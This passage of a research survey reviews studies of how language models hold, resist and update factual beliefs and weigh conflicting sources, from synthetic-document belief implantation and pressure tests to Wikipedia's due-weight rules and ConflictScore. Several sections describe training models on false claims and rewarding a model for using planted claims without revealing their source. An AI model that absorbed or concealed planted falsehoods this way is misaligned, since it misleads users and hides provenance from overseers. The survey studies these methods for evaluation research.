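Familiar fiction may affect a model less because the model has already learned which context it belongs to. A sentence about Bikini Bottom fits with everything else written about the cartoon and gives no reason to doubt facts about real places. But the models may also have been making a reasonable inference about the document, since after a hundred sentences about cities that don't exist, the next unfamiliar city is more likely to be invented too. The statements that models stopped treating as true fit this explanation fairly well, since they often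 involved rare words or ambiguous names such as Lima, which is a city in Ohio as well as the capital of Peru.

Dies and colleagues also ran a version with probes, in which the corresponding rates stayed below 8%, but the two versions aren't equivalent. For the probes, the researchers relabeled fictional or invented statements as true and trained a new classifier. The model itself didn't change, and it read each test statement without the 100 others. The low rates therefore show that the classifier was stable. They are little evidence of whether the added text changed the model's activations, so we can't conclude from them that the models kept their beliefs internally while changing their answers.

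### Answers under pressure

A model that gives the same answer every time may still change it when challenged. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, selected 995 questions that a version of Qwen3 had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. When they added misleading text to the prompt, accuracy fell to 33.8%. For example, the model consistently named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but switched to Jacob Palis when several simulated colleagues gave that name.

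The misleading text didn't always contradict the right answer. When the right answer was Newton, for example, some prompts simply gave correct facts about Leibniz, to test whether mentioning him was enough to change the model's answer.

Xu and colleagues suspected that a model would hold on to a fact better if it also knew the facts around it. They asked about eight related facts for each question on average, and combined the results in a score:

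$$S = \hat p(\text{target}) \times \left(\prod_{i=1}^{m} \hat p_i\right)^{1/m}$$

The first factor is the share of attempts in which the model answers the main question correctly, and $\hat p_i$ is the same share for related question *i*. Suppose a model always gets the main question right but gets four related questions right 90%, 90%, 80% and 20% of the time. The product of those four shares is 0.1296, and its fourth root is 0.6, so the score is 0.6 instead of 1.

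The researchers then compared roughly the highest-scoring third of the questions with an equal number of the lowest-scoring ones. The models had answered all the questions in both groups correctly every time.

| Model | Accuracy lost, high scores | Accuracy lost, low scores |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 16.0 points | 25.7 points |
| Qwen3 | 17.6 points | 28.8 points |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 11.3 points | 22.6 points |
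| OLMo 2 | 18.7 points | 28.3 points |

Related knowledge clearly predicts resistance to pressure, although even the high-scoring answers were still quite vulnerable. This fits the argument that a true claim gains support from the other claims it connects with. But a fringe theory with many supporting details could gain the same protection, and this experiment tested only correct answers.

Changing an answer isn't always a mistake, since a model that never did so could never be corrected. A person who can't remember much about the International Mathematical Union should probably defer to several colleagues who agree with each other. Challenging a model's answer therefore measures how much it trusts the challenger as well as how firmly it holds the claim.

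### How deep an implanted claim goes

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) includes all four tests and measures what the researchers call belief depth. They tried to make Llama 3.3 70B accept 24 false claims, which ranged from plausible recent events to absurdities. One claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, and another was that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square.

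The researchers compared three ways of implanting a claim in a model. The first was a persuasive prompt, the best of 20 they tried. The second, model editing, directly alters the model's internal numbers connected with a fact. The third was training the model on 40,000 synthetic documents that assumed the claim was true, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

The researchers tested whether a claim guided other answers by asking questions that didn't mention it. For the cake claim, the model had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Prompting and synthetic documents usually produced answers that fit the false claims, except the most absurd ones, but direct editing usually did not.

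To challenge the false claims, the researchers told the models that they had been trained on something false, asked them to find errors in a text that repeated the claim, and had another model argue against it for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim, while models trained on documents mostly kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the other model. A version of Qwen3 trained on documents in the same way usually kept its false claims even when it wrote up to 1,200 tokens of critical reasoning before answering.

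A standard truth probe did not detect this difference. It classified most of the implanted claims as true whether they came from a prompt or from documents, so a "true" reading doesn't show that the model will keep to a claim when someone argues against it.

Slocum and colleagues then built a stricter probe. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and looked for a direction that separated the false claims from the true ones, including claims left out of the probe's training. The probe identified most of the false claims from synthetic documents, but missed all those about events after the model's training cutoff and three of the five about earlier events. It partly detected how normal a statement seemed, so it may not have been measuring falsehood. The synthetic documents also used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

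Some models also accepted a claim in one setting and rejected it in another, so a single label of "believes" or "doesn't believe" can't describe them. The model trained on the false law of gravity applied it to physics problems, but correctly identified it as an error when asked to criticize a text.

How plausible the original model found a claim strongly affected the results. The probability it gave to a false answer in a multiple-choice test explained about 60% of the variation in the implanted claim's scores on most tests. The variety of training documents also mattered, but only on some tests. Training on 40,000 paraphrases of one description worked about as well as training on varied documents when the researchers asked about the claim directly, but much worse when they asked about its consequences.

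The apparent credibility of the people and institutions in the documents made no clear difference. Models favored newspapers over novels in the earlier experiments, but those experiments set sources against each other. All the synthetic documents here supported the same claim, so there was less need to distinguish between them.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026) show in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* how a test can stop working when developers train against it. They wanted Qwen3-8B to accept any new claim placed in a special tag as its own knowledge, so they trained it on synthetic documents about many false claims, putting a short statement of the claim in the tag before each document. After training on 10,000 claims, the model treated new ones as true without mentioning the prompt in 86% of its answers to simple questions, compared with 9% before training. The researchers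 then added reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for using a claim without citing the tag. This could just teach the model to hide where the claim came from, and they write that "behavior alone cannot prove that the model believes the fact".

They therefore examined the model's activations with a Jacobian lens, which translates activations in the middle of the network into the words they make the model more likely to produce. When the original model processed a false claim, words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared much more often than usual. In the trained model, these words appeared about as rarely as they did for true claims. Yet when users pushed back, this model gave up its claims more readily than models trained on thousands of documents about a single claim. The researchers had also fitted the lens to the original model, so it may be less accurate on the trained one.

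### Guess the Capital

A model can also answer every direct question in line with an implanted claim, even though the claim has little effect on its decisions. Tian and Rizoiu tested this by training eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", using 1,000 statements for each targeted country. They trained matching control models on the same number of true statements, in the same places, so that any difference would come from the false content, not the extra training.

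They then used the models' answers to play a game. The board showed the true capital, the false one and six other cities. The model never saw the board. It answered seven true-or-false questions, each about whether the country's capital was one of four named cities. They then used a fixed rule to pick the city that best matched the seven answers.

Any two cities are on the same side in three questions and on opposite sides in four. A model that consistently took Berlin for the capital of France would favor Berlin on all four questions that separate it from Paris, and the rule would pick Berlin. If the model gets only one answer wrong, Paris still wins. Berlin can beat Paris only if the model favors it on at least three of those four questions, or on two of them and Berlin wins the tie-break.

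The direct test compared how likely the model was to complete sentences about the country with each of the two capitals. In the table, "control" means a model trained on the true statements.

| Model | Prefers false capital when asked directly | Game picks false capital: control | Game picks false capital: false training | Game picks true capital: control | Game picks true capital: false training |
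|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% | 21.3% | 56.5% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100.0% | 1.6% | 5.6% | 88.7% | 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2% | 1.8% | 4.9% | 91.4% | 87.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.4% | 2.4% | 6.8% | 84.7% | 79.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 95.8% | 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% | 13.4% | 88.1% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% | 2.7% | 99.4% | 96.1% |
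| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | 2.6% | 6.4% | 84.2% | 78.9% |

When asked directly, every model almost always preferred the false capital, but the game picked it at most about a fifth of the time. The game's rule, which is designed to correct occasional errors, explains only part of this gap, because when Tian and Rizoiu looked at a single question that separated the two cities, the smallest model favored the false capital's side on just 42.4% of boards, compared with 27% to 29% for the control models.

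A simpler reason may be that the direct test resembles the training. The models were trained repeatedly on "The capital of France is Berlin" and then had to complete nearly the same sentence, whereas the game's questions were not in their training. The false training could change how the models completed a familiar phrase while leaving much of what they had learned about Paris intact.

Training on false claims also led, in the game, to more wrong guesses of cities other than the false capital. Gemma's accuracy fell by 26.4 points, but it picked the false capital only 10.3 points more often. If some answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, the best match can be a third city. Counting only how often a model chose Berlin would miss these other errors.

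The opposite mismatch also occurred. With 500 false statements per country, the two smallest models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, so those facts passed the direct test. But in the smallest model they accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which the game's choice changed from the true capital to the false one, compared with about 3 between two models that had both trained on true statements. The direct test counts a preference of any size as a pass, and on these facts the average preference for the true capital had shrunk from 18.4 nats per token to 0.15. The true capital went from being about 100 million times as likely per token as the false one to 1.2 times as likely.

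### What correction did not repair

Tian and Rizoiu then tried two ways to undo the damage. One was further training on text that left out the false statements, which didn't work. In one study, a Qwen model began its answer with the false capital on 146 of 165 prompts after this training, up from 121 before.

Training on the true statements fixed the direct answers. In the version where false statements had replaced the true ones, the corrected models preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of comparisons. But in the game they picked the true capital only 10.8% of the time, slightly below the 12.5% expected from choosing one of eight cards at random. Control models given the same correction picked it 88.4% of the time.

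The corrected models seem to have lost the ability to answer the kind of question used in the game, not just one fact. They did not still treat the false capitals as true, since only 25 of 825 boards ended with the false capital. On 696 boards, the model passed all five direct tests but the game still ended with a wrong city. The models answered "true" to about half of the game's questions, whether or not that was right. On questions that named both capitals or neither, where confusing Paris with Berlin makes no difference, they got 39.1% right, against 86.1% for the corrected controls.

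This failure may be unusual. It comes from three runs, in which the false capitals were also the capitals of other targeted countries, so correction had to reassign each city to its own country. When the false statements appeared alongside the true ones instead of replacing them, correction lowered accuracy in the game from 88.8% to 82.7%. Llama and Gemma lost accuracy after correction even when they had never been trained on the false statements, so the extra training itself caused at least some of their loss.

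### Arson arrests without the number

Tian and Rizoiu's other experiment used real misinformation, the Facebook posts that misreported legal action against 183 people as 183 arrests for arson. They trained each copy of a Qwen3.5 model on one of three sets of text: the misleading posts, corrected versions of the posts, or unrelated neutral text. The 100 passages made up only 1.76% of the training tokens. They then gave three copies from each condition 12 prompts, such as requests for a summary or a public briefing about the fires.

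| Training text | Answers that asserted arson arrests |
|---|---|
| Misleading posts | 15 of 36 |
| Corrected posts | 3 of 36 |
| Neutral text | 1 of 36 |

Ten of the twelve prompts didn't mention arson, and the answers to those ten contained 13 of the 15 assertions. The three copies trained on the misleading posts made 5, 2 and 8 assertions in 12 answers each, so the exact rate is uncertain.

Only seven of the 15 assertions gave the number 183. Others gave 133, 18 or 13, so a search for the false number would have missed more than half of the answers that repeated the story.

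The researchers wrote passages that varied the number and the wording separately, to find out which part of the posts the model had learned the story from. They collected 12 answers for each combination and counted how many stated that people had been arrested for arson.

| Number in the passages | "Charged" over deliberately lit fires | "Arrested" for arson |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
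| 183 | 0 of 12 | 8 of 12 |

The wording produced the assertions, and the number had little effect on them. Models that read about 183 charges repeated the number in 5 of 12 answers, but without mentioning any arrests.

Tian and Rizoiu treat "24 people were arrested for arson" as a false account with a correct number. This is rather strict, because ABC News also used "arrested" for the same 24 people in an otherwise accurate report, and omitting "alleged" is the more important error. The claim that police arrested 183 arsonists distorts the facts far more. The experiment shows that a model can learn a number and the story around it separately, but counting both kinds of answer as the same error makes the story look uniformly false.

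The researchers also tested whether the posts affected decisions. They asked the models how many people police had charged with deliberately lighting fires, and checked whether each reply was above 50 and above 100. The correct number, 24, is below both. As training continued, the models that had read the misleading posts gave exactly 183 less often, falling from 22 of 48 replies to 3 of 48. Their wrong decisions still rose from 78 of 96 to 86 of 96, because they replaced 183 with other numbers that were also too high.

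Not all of these errors came from the posts. Models trained on neutral text instead of the posts made 68 wrong decisions out of 96 and often gave the number 133. Corrected posts reduced the errors to 48, but by the end of training no model answered 24, not even those trained on the corrections.

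## How much weight each side of a contested claim is due

For the bushfires, a police announcement gives the right number, so anyone can check whether a model's answer is too high. No comparable source settles a contested claim, such as whether minimum wages eliminate many jobs. Informed people disagree about that, and an assistant asked about it still has to divide space and confidence between the sides.

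There are four common standards for deciding how much weight each side of a contested claim is due. Popularity weights each view by how many people hold it, while expert opinion counts only people who have studied the matter. Strength of evidence weights each view by the observations and arguments behind it, regardless of who holds it. Equal treatment gives every side the same weight.

| Claim | Popularity | Expert opinion | Strength of evidence | Equal treatment |
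|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astronauts float because they are too far away for gravity to matter | Considerable | Almost none | Almost none | Half |
| NASA staged the Moon landings | Some | Almost none | Almost none | Half |
| Continents move (in 1935) | Little | Little | Arguable: matching fossils, but no adequate force | Half |
| Minimum wages cost many jobs | Substantial | Substantial | Depends on the increase and the workers | Half |

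Pretraining comes closest to weighing claims by popularity, but it counts documents instead of people. Someone who posts every day about the Moon landings affects the count more than a thousand people who accept the landings and never write about them.

Strength of evidence looks like the best standard, because evidence makes a claim more or less likely to be true. But somebody has to judge how strong the evidence is, and people who disagree about a contested claim usually disagree about that too. Equal treatment avoids that judgment, which suits questions of value. On factual questions, it has the same weakness as a tally. For example, the view that minimum wages cost jobs gets half the weight if there are two sides, but two thirds if we split it into "many jobs" and "a few jobs".

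"Weight" can mean the space a claim gets in an answer or the confidence that the claim is true. For example, a user who asks what Moon landing conspiracy theorists believe needs several paragraphs about a theory that is almost certainly false.

### Wikipedia's rule of due weight

Wikipedia's volunteers have worked on this problem since 2001. Their neutrality policy requires an article to represent all significant views published in reliable sources "in proportion to the prominence of each", in the words of a discussion of minority views on Wikipedia. A view's popularity with the public or Wikipedia's editors doesn't count. The rule is therefore a version of the expert standard, with published sources standing in for experts.

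Jimmy Wales, one of Wikipedia's founders, gave a rule of thumb in 2003. If most people in a field hold a view, an editor should be able to find it easily in standard reference works. If a significant minority holds it, the editor should be able to name prominent supporters. A view that only a tiny minority holds doesn't belong on Wikipedia, except perhaps in an article about the view itself. For example, the article on the Earth doesn't directly mention modern belief in a flat Earth, but the article on the flat Earth can describe the idea in detail.

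CAPipedia, a wiki of the US Civil Air Patrol, has a copy of Wikipedia's fringe theories guideline, which adds rules for less obvious cases. Editors should state simple facts without attributing them to anyone, because "biologist X believes that humans and chimpanzees share an ancestor" suggests that other biologists don't. They should measure a view's support across the whole field, not only among specialists who promote it. This partly addresses the problem that homeopaths have studied homeopathy more than most chemists have. If experts have never considered an idea, editors shouldn't call it accepted or rejected.

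The guideline also covers theories that hardly anyone except their supporters writes about. Such a theory may have few published criticisms, and editors must not let readers take this to mean that everyone else accepts it. A model that counts reports faces the same lack of criticism. Wikipedia's editors can make up for it by using good websites that aren't peer-reviewed, provided the theory's own literature isn't either, but pretraining has no equivalent step.

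### Does due weight protect orthodoxy?

Critics say these rules entrench whatever experts currently believe. One question in the discussion of minority views is whether editors should exclude a published author's arguments "merely because they oppose the mainstream". Wales's rule keeps out the view of a tiny minority even if it is true and its supporters can prove it. Under the guideline, editors also should not use Wikipedia to counter systemic bias in institutions such as universities. If a discipline's journals wrongly reject an idea, Wikipedia will repeat the error, and students who rely on Wikipedia may never hear of the idea.

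Defenders reply that an encyclopedia reports the current state of knowledge, and its editors can't predict how that will change. If experts change their minds, editors change the article. Volunteers are also not well qualified to decide which rejected theory deserves an exception, since supporters of every such theory are sure that theirs does. Wikipedia's *Neutrality does not mean relativism* summarizes policies under which editors can't add a claim just because they are sure it is true.

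The guideline separates pseudoscience from "alternative theoretical formulations", in which scientists try to explain strong and puzzling evidence without discarding basic laws of nature. It uses continental drift as an example. Wegener's evidence of matching fossils put his theory in the second group. But that classification is made with hindsight, and it would only have kept the theory from being called pseudoscience. A 1935 article that followed the rules would still have given drift little space.

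The defenders' reply works well for an encyclopedia that only reports what geologists think, but less well for an assistant that states the same view as fact, as in "continents don't move". Wikipedia's editors can also correct an article the day after experts change their minds, while a model keeps what it learned until someone trains it further or gives it newer documents.

### Seventy percent of experts and a 70% chance

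If 70% of experts accept a claim, it doesn't follow that we should be 70% confident that it is true. How confident we should be also depends on how the experts reached their opinions. In every row below except the last, we start by treating the claim as equally likely to be true or false.

| How 100 experts reached their opinions | Share who accept the claim | Probability that it is true |
|---|---|---|
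| Each judged independently and is right 60% of the time | 70% | Almost 100% |
| All read the same study, of a kind that is right 80% of the time, and 70 found it convincing | 70% | About 80% |
| All saw the same evidence and correctly judged that it makes the claim 55% likely | 100% | 55% |
| 70 are homeopaths and the claim is that homeopathy works | 70% | Very low |

With the log-odds weights from truth discovery, the 30 experts in the first row who reject the claim cancel out 30 who accept it. Each of the other 40 multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so together they make the claim about 11 million times as likely to be true as false. In the second row, whether an expert found the study convincing depends on temperament, so the vote adds no evidence beyond the study itself. Real disciplines fall between these rows, because experts share most of their evidence but not all of it.

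Averaging the experts' own probabilities doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose two experts each consider a claim 70% likely. If they relied on the same evidence, 70% is the right answer. If each had separate evidence and started from even odds, the combined odds are (7/3)², or 5.4 to 1, and the claim is 84% likely.

An assistant can avoid some of this trouble by reporting the share of experts who hold a view, without converting it into a probability that the view is true. To convert it, the assistant would need to know how independent the experts are, and a survey that found 70% agreement usually doesn't measure that.

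### Answers that are more popular than expected

Sometimes a minority knows something that the majority doesn't. In a 2017 paper in *Nature*, Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a way to find such cases by asking people both what they think the answer is and how they think others will answer. The method picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted, which the researchers call "surprisingly popular".

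One example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because Philadelphia is large and famous, but the capital is Harrisburg. People who know this also tend to know that others get it wrong. Suppose that 60 out of 100 people answer yes and predict, on average, that 80% of people will agree with them. The other 40 answer no but expect, on average, that 65% of people will say yes. The average prediction across all 100 is then 74% for yes and 26% for no. Since 40% actually said no, "no" is surprisingly popular, and the method correctly picks it over the majority's answer.

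To see why this can work in general, suppose everyone understands that 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60% would if it weren't. Someone who is unsure will predict a figure between 60% and 90%. Philadelphia isn't the capital, so the actual figure is 60% and the average prediction for yes is too high. If it were the capital, the actual figure would be 90% and the average prediction would be too low. Either way, more people give the true answer than predicted.

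The method fails if people misjudge what others believe. If 6% of people think NASA staged the Moon landings but the average prediction is 4%, the conspiracy theory is surprisingly popular, so the method selects it. The method would also have given little support to Wegener's theory of continental drift if geologists in 1935 had known exactly how few of their colleagues accepted it.

Web text seldom contains the information the method needs. Authors state their own views but rarely estimate what percentage of people share them, and the people who write about a subject aren't a representative sample of those with an opinion on it. Phrases like "contrary to popular belief" come closest, because they give both an answer and a prediction that most people will disagree. A model could learn that such phrases often introduce a correction. But conspiracy theorists also say that most people disagree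 with them, so the phrase alone doesn't distinguish a correction from a conspiracy theory.

### Government records and social media posts

The easiest way to test how models weigh sources in practice is to put documents that disagree into a prompt. Assistants that search the web constantly encounter such disagreements. Schuster and colleagues, who found the preference for government and newspaper sources, built 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables about fictional people, buildings and products, among other things. The tables in each pair differed in one detail, such as a person's date of birth, and both versions were equally plausible.

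The sources were fictional too. They included invented newspapers, government agencies such as a town's civil registry, ordinary names, and social media accounts like @GrantedMortal7505. The researchers asked 13 open models to choose between the two versions, first without sources and then with them, and measured the change:

$$SP = P(A\mid \text{with sources}) - P(A\mid \text{without sources})$$

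If a model gives version A a probability of 0.55 when no sources are given, and 0.70 when a government agency supports A and a social media user supports B, its preference for the government is 15 percentage points. The researchers ran every pair in both orders because models often favor whichever option comes first.

All the models preferred a version with a source to one without. Eleven of the 13 ranked government and newspapers above people and social media users, and government ranked highest overall. When sources differed only in popularity, models favored newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title mattered much less.

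When the researchers asked directly which source was more credible, the models usually ranked the sources the same way, but with a stronger preference. In 38 of 195 comparisons, however, they significantly preferred one source when asked directly and the other when choosing between facts. A model's answer about credibility is therefore an imperfect predictor of which source's version it will use.

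Most models also chose a version when they could have replied "Can't be answered". The smallest OLMo 2 model gave that option an average probability of 0.2% when no sources were named, although it then had no basis for choosing a version. Qwen2.5-32B gave it the highest probability, 59.4%, which fell to 45.8% when the sources were named.

This ranking isn't a good rule for every subject. Schuster and colleagues mention a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. A model that always ranked newspapers above individuals would wrongly favor *Pravda* here.

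### Repetition against credibility

The researchers then set a government source against social media users and gave the users' version extra support in three ways.

| Support for the social media version | Average change in preference | Version the models favored |
|---|---|---|
| Two users, each with a copy of the table | 33.9 points | Social media |
| Two users named above one table | 6.2 points | Government |
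| One user, with the same table twice | 30.0 points | Social media |

A claim should gain weight when a second independent witness supports it, but not when the same person's statement is copied. The models instead gave weight to copies and barely responded to a second named source unless the text was also repeated. They even favored a repeated claim with no source over one with a named source. Truth discovery algorithms that detect copying would ignore the repeated table.

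Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but in most cases not enough to restore their original ranking. Fine-tuning worked better. Schuster and colleagues kept a frozen copy of Gemma-3-4B as a teacher and trained a second copy, the student, to give the teacher's original answers even when a table appeared twice. The loss was

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.2\,D_{KL}\big(f_t(C_U)\,\|\,f_s(C_U)\big) + 0.8\,D_{KL}\big(f_t(C_U)\,\|\,f_s(C_R)\big)$$

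Here $f_t$ and $f_s$ are the teacher's and the student's answer probabilities, $C_U$ is a prompt without repetition, and $C_R$ is the same prompt with one table repeated. The first term keeps the student's ordinary preferences close to the teacher's. The second penalizes the student for changing its answer because of the repetition.

The training used only newspapers and people as sources, while the test used government agencies and social media users. Together, the training and a prompt about credibility cut the effect of repeating an unattributed table that conflicted with a government source from 45.9 points to 9.6. The model's ordinary preference for the government source over no source also fell, from 29.6 points to 21.5, so the model became less sensitive to sources.

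This is a promising result for one small model on a narrow task. The researchers acknowledge that deleting the duplicate table would have been a simpler solution. On the web, repeated claims are worded differently, and some come from people who checked them independently. Nobody has tested whether the trained model can tell these independent reports from reworded copies.

### An agency's budget, according to fan fiction

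The sources in that experiment were all places where a reader might find a fact. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, also included fiction. They had GPT-4o write about invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters in the styles of *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the *New York Times*, Wikipedia, Reddit, 4chan and fan fiction, and in rambling, conspiratorial documents with no named author. Each document came with a web address or a note that its source was unknown, and irrelevant web pages surrounded it in the prompt. They instructed the models to disregard untrustworthy sources.

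In the first task, only an untrustworthy document contained the answer, so the model should have declined to answer. In the second, a reliable document gave a slightly different answer. In the third, the model had to write a factual summary based on a reliable and an unreliable document, each with its own details. The table shows error rates with fan fiction as the unreliable source and, in the second and third tasks, *Britannica* as the reliable one.

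| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o4-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline to answer from fan fiction | 99.8% | 71.3% | 96.7% | 99.8% |
| Choose *Britannica* when the two conflict | 24.3% | 6.7% | 2.3% | 2.8% |
| Keep fan fiction out of a summary | 29.5% | 6.7% | 33.5% | 48.7% |

The models that reason before answering (all but GPT-4o) usually chose *Britannica* over fan fiction, so they could tell the two apart. But o3 almost always answered from fan fiction when that was its only source. The weight a model gives a source therefore depends on which other sources are available, and a ranking of sources doesn't show whether the model would rely on a given one if it had no other.

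The models' mistakes on the first task are partly excusable. If an agency appears only in a story, a question about its budget could be about the story, like a quiz question about where Sherlock Holmes lived. But the prompt had told the models to ignore such sources, and their written reasoning sometimes reflected this. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that fan fiction "is creative writing, not a factual source", then included a grant program from the story in its summary.

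Most models did worse on real news articles, perhaps because reliable and unreliable articles looked more alike. Ahdritz and Kleiman paired Reuters articles with articles from unreliable sites and added a conflicting detail, such as whether the former US secretary of state Colin Powell wore a yellow or a pink shirt. Gemini 2.5 Pro's error rate rose to 24%, but few of its errors were wrong answers, because it declined to answer 22% of the time. It often explained that Reuters was more trustworthy but still said it didn't know. The test counts this as an error, though a cautious person might also hesitate over such a detail.

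These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and several newer generations have replaced them, so the percentages describe a problem to check for, not how current assistants behave.

### Acknowledging that sources disagree

Good sources disagree on contested claims, so choosing the better source may not be enough. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) measures whether an answer acknowledges this disagreement. Like FActScore, it splits the answer into atomic claims, but it compares each claim with every document separately. A language model labels each document as supporting the claim, contradicting it or being irrelevant.

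The first of their two scores is the share of claims that at least one document supports and at least one contradicts. The second averages the following ratio over all claims, where $D^+$ is the set of supporting documents and $D^-$ the set of contradicting ones:

$$\frac{|D^-|}{|D^+|+|D^-|}$$

Suppose two documents recommend vaccination and two describe exceptions for people with severe allergies. Two documents support "Everyone should get vaccinated" and two contradict it. All four support "Most people should get vaccinated, but some with severe allergies shouldn't", because the method counts a document that supports part of a claim. FActScore would count both sentences as supported, since each has at least one supporting document.

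The labels seem fairly reliable. On 2,293 test cases, the method correctly identified whether a claim had conflicting evidence 93% of the time. The researchers examined 50 of its errors and found that 28 came from mistakes in the original answer key.

They then asked three models to write short reports on 100 controversial subjects using conflicting documents. One prompt didn't mention the disagreement, a second asked the model to hedge and consider all perspectives, and a third gave detailed rules for attributing claims and noting conflicts.

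| Model | Claims with conflicting evidence: plain prompt | Asked to hedge | Detailed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 51.3% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 52.7% | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 53.9% | 52.0% | 55.8% |

Asking for balance hardly changed the scores, but this may reflect the scoring method more than the reports. Liu and colleagues point out that a report saying "A found job losses; B found none" splits into two claims, each of which some document contradicts. Such a report could therefore score badly even though it describes the disagreement accurately, as Wikipedia's rules recommend.

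The two scores also weigh the sides of a claim differently. The first treats a claim that nine documents support and one contradicts the same as an even split, which is close to giving both sides equal weight. The second gives the 9-to-1 claim a ratio of 0.1, which is close to weighting each side by its number of documents. Neither score depends on how reliable the documents are, so a model could improve its score by hedging about the Moon landings whenever a search returned one conspiracy site.

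Telling a model about the conflicts improved its answers on TruthfulQA. The model first answered from ten search results and then reconsidered. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.0%, compared with 86.8% when a prompt only encouraged it to consider the evidence. On questions where the method found a conflict, the model corrected 37 of 50 wrong answers and changed 5 of 171 right answers to wrong ones. Three other models gained less, between 1.0 and 2.4 points over their first answers.

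Judging a claim by how many documents support it can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. In one case, a model first answered correctly that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum, but not chewing it. It switched to the wrong answer after noticing that several authoritative-looking documents described chewing it as illegal.

### How much evidence an answer is worth

Two people can both consider a claim 50% likely, one because they have read almost nothing and the other because they have read a hundred studies that split evenly. A new study should move the first person much more. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models keep track of this difference. It used coin tosses because the right answer is easy to calculate.

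If every possible bias of the coin seems equally likely at first, then after *k* heads in *n* tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is

$$p = \frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

One head in two tosses and 20 heads in 40 both give 0.5 as the estimated chance of heads. After one more head, the first estimate rises to 0.60 and the second only to 0.51.

To measure this, the researchers gave models evidence with different proportions of heads, added *m* new tosses, and worked out how strongly the final estimate depended on the old evidence (*a*) and on the new tosses (*S*). The old evidence is then worth

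$$w = m\,\frac{a}{S}$$

new tosses. If the old evidence has four times as much influence as 16 new tosses, it is worth 64. For an ideal observer who has seen 64 tosses, the answer should be 64 whether the evidence was a list of every toss or just a count of heads and tails.

The models departed from this in both directions. Across nine open models, 64 tosses carried the weight of between 20 and 53 tosses when the prompt listed them, and between 9 and 151 when it gave them as a count. The wording of the question also mattered, as the results for these three models show.

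| Model | Expected heads in 100 tosses: list | Same question: count | Chance of heads next: list | Same question: count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

The largest model was no closer to 64 than the small ones. Li and colleagues think the models work out the amount of evidence again from the text each time they answer, rather than storing it. Models that first wrote out the counts while reasoning gave the evidence a weight of 58 to 67 in either form, which supports this view. When they miscounted, their answers followed the wrong count.

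If this carries over to contested claims, an assistant could respond differently to a new minimum wage study depending on whether it had read 64 earlier studies or one review of them, even if it started from the same estimate. But coin tosses are a much simpler case, because they are independent and all count equally, while studies differ in quality and often use the same data.

### What a prompt can show about training

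These tests deliberately exclude most of what a model learned about particular claims in pretraining. Schuster and colleagues invented the people and agencies in their documents, as did Ahdritz and Kleiman, so that models couldn't rely on memory. Li and colleagues used new coins. The tests therefore measure a general habit of trusting some kinds of text more than others, which the models must have acquired in training. But all the models had gone through post-training, so the results can't show whether the habit came from web text or from the examples and rewards used in post-training.

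They also don't show how much a government website moved a model towards a claim during pretraining. When documents are in the prompt, the model can compare them and read their sources. In pretraining it usually sees them at different times, often without a web address. The fine-tuning experiments with invented biographies are closer to that process, and the models in them also preferred newspapers to social media. That agreement is encouraging, but the preferences may differ in size or cause.

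Repeating a claim increases its influence on a language model, whether the repetition is in the pretraining data or in the prompt. But copying a phrase that appears twice in a prompt may involve quite different computations from learning a claim that appears in a thousand documents, so removing one effect may leave the other unchanged.

Li and colleagues suggest, but didn't run, a test of beliefs that come from fine-tuning. Researchers would train one copy of a model on many examples of the evidence and another on the probability itself, so that both copies give the same probability. They would then show both copies the same contrary evidence and compare how far each one's probability moved. For contested claims, it would also be useful to vary the number of independent sources and the number of repetitions separately in the training documents, as Schuster and colleagues did in their prompts.

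## Proposed approaches in training data and after pretraining

Models train on most web pages without their URLs, and because they learn to match how often claims appear in the training text, they give a widely repeated myth a high probability no matter who repeated it. Developers can respond by labeling documents before pretraining, changing which documents they include, or training the model further after pretraining. Few experiments on these methods tested whether a model distinguishes facts from fiction or fringe theories. Most measured general knowledge or training speed, so they provide only indirect evidence on that question.

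### Topic prefixes

When training text is split into chunks, a sentence from Wikipedia's article on Barack Obama may call him only "he", so a model may connect it with another politician. In *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022) tried adding the article's title to the start of each sentence as a "topic prefix".

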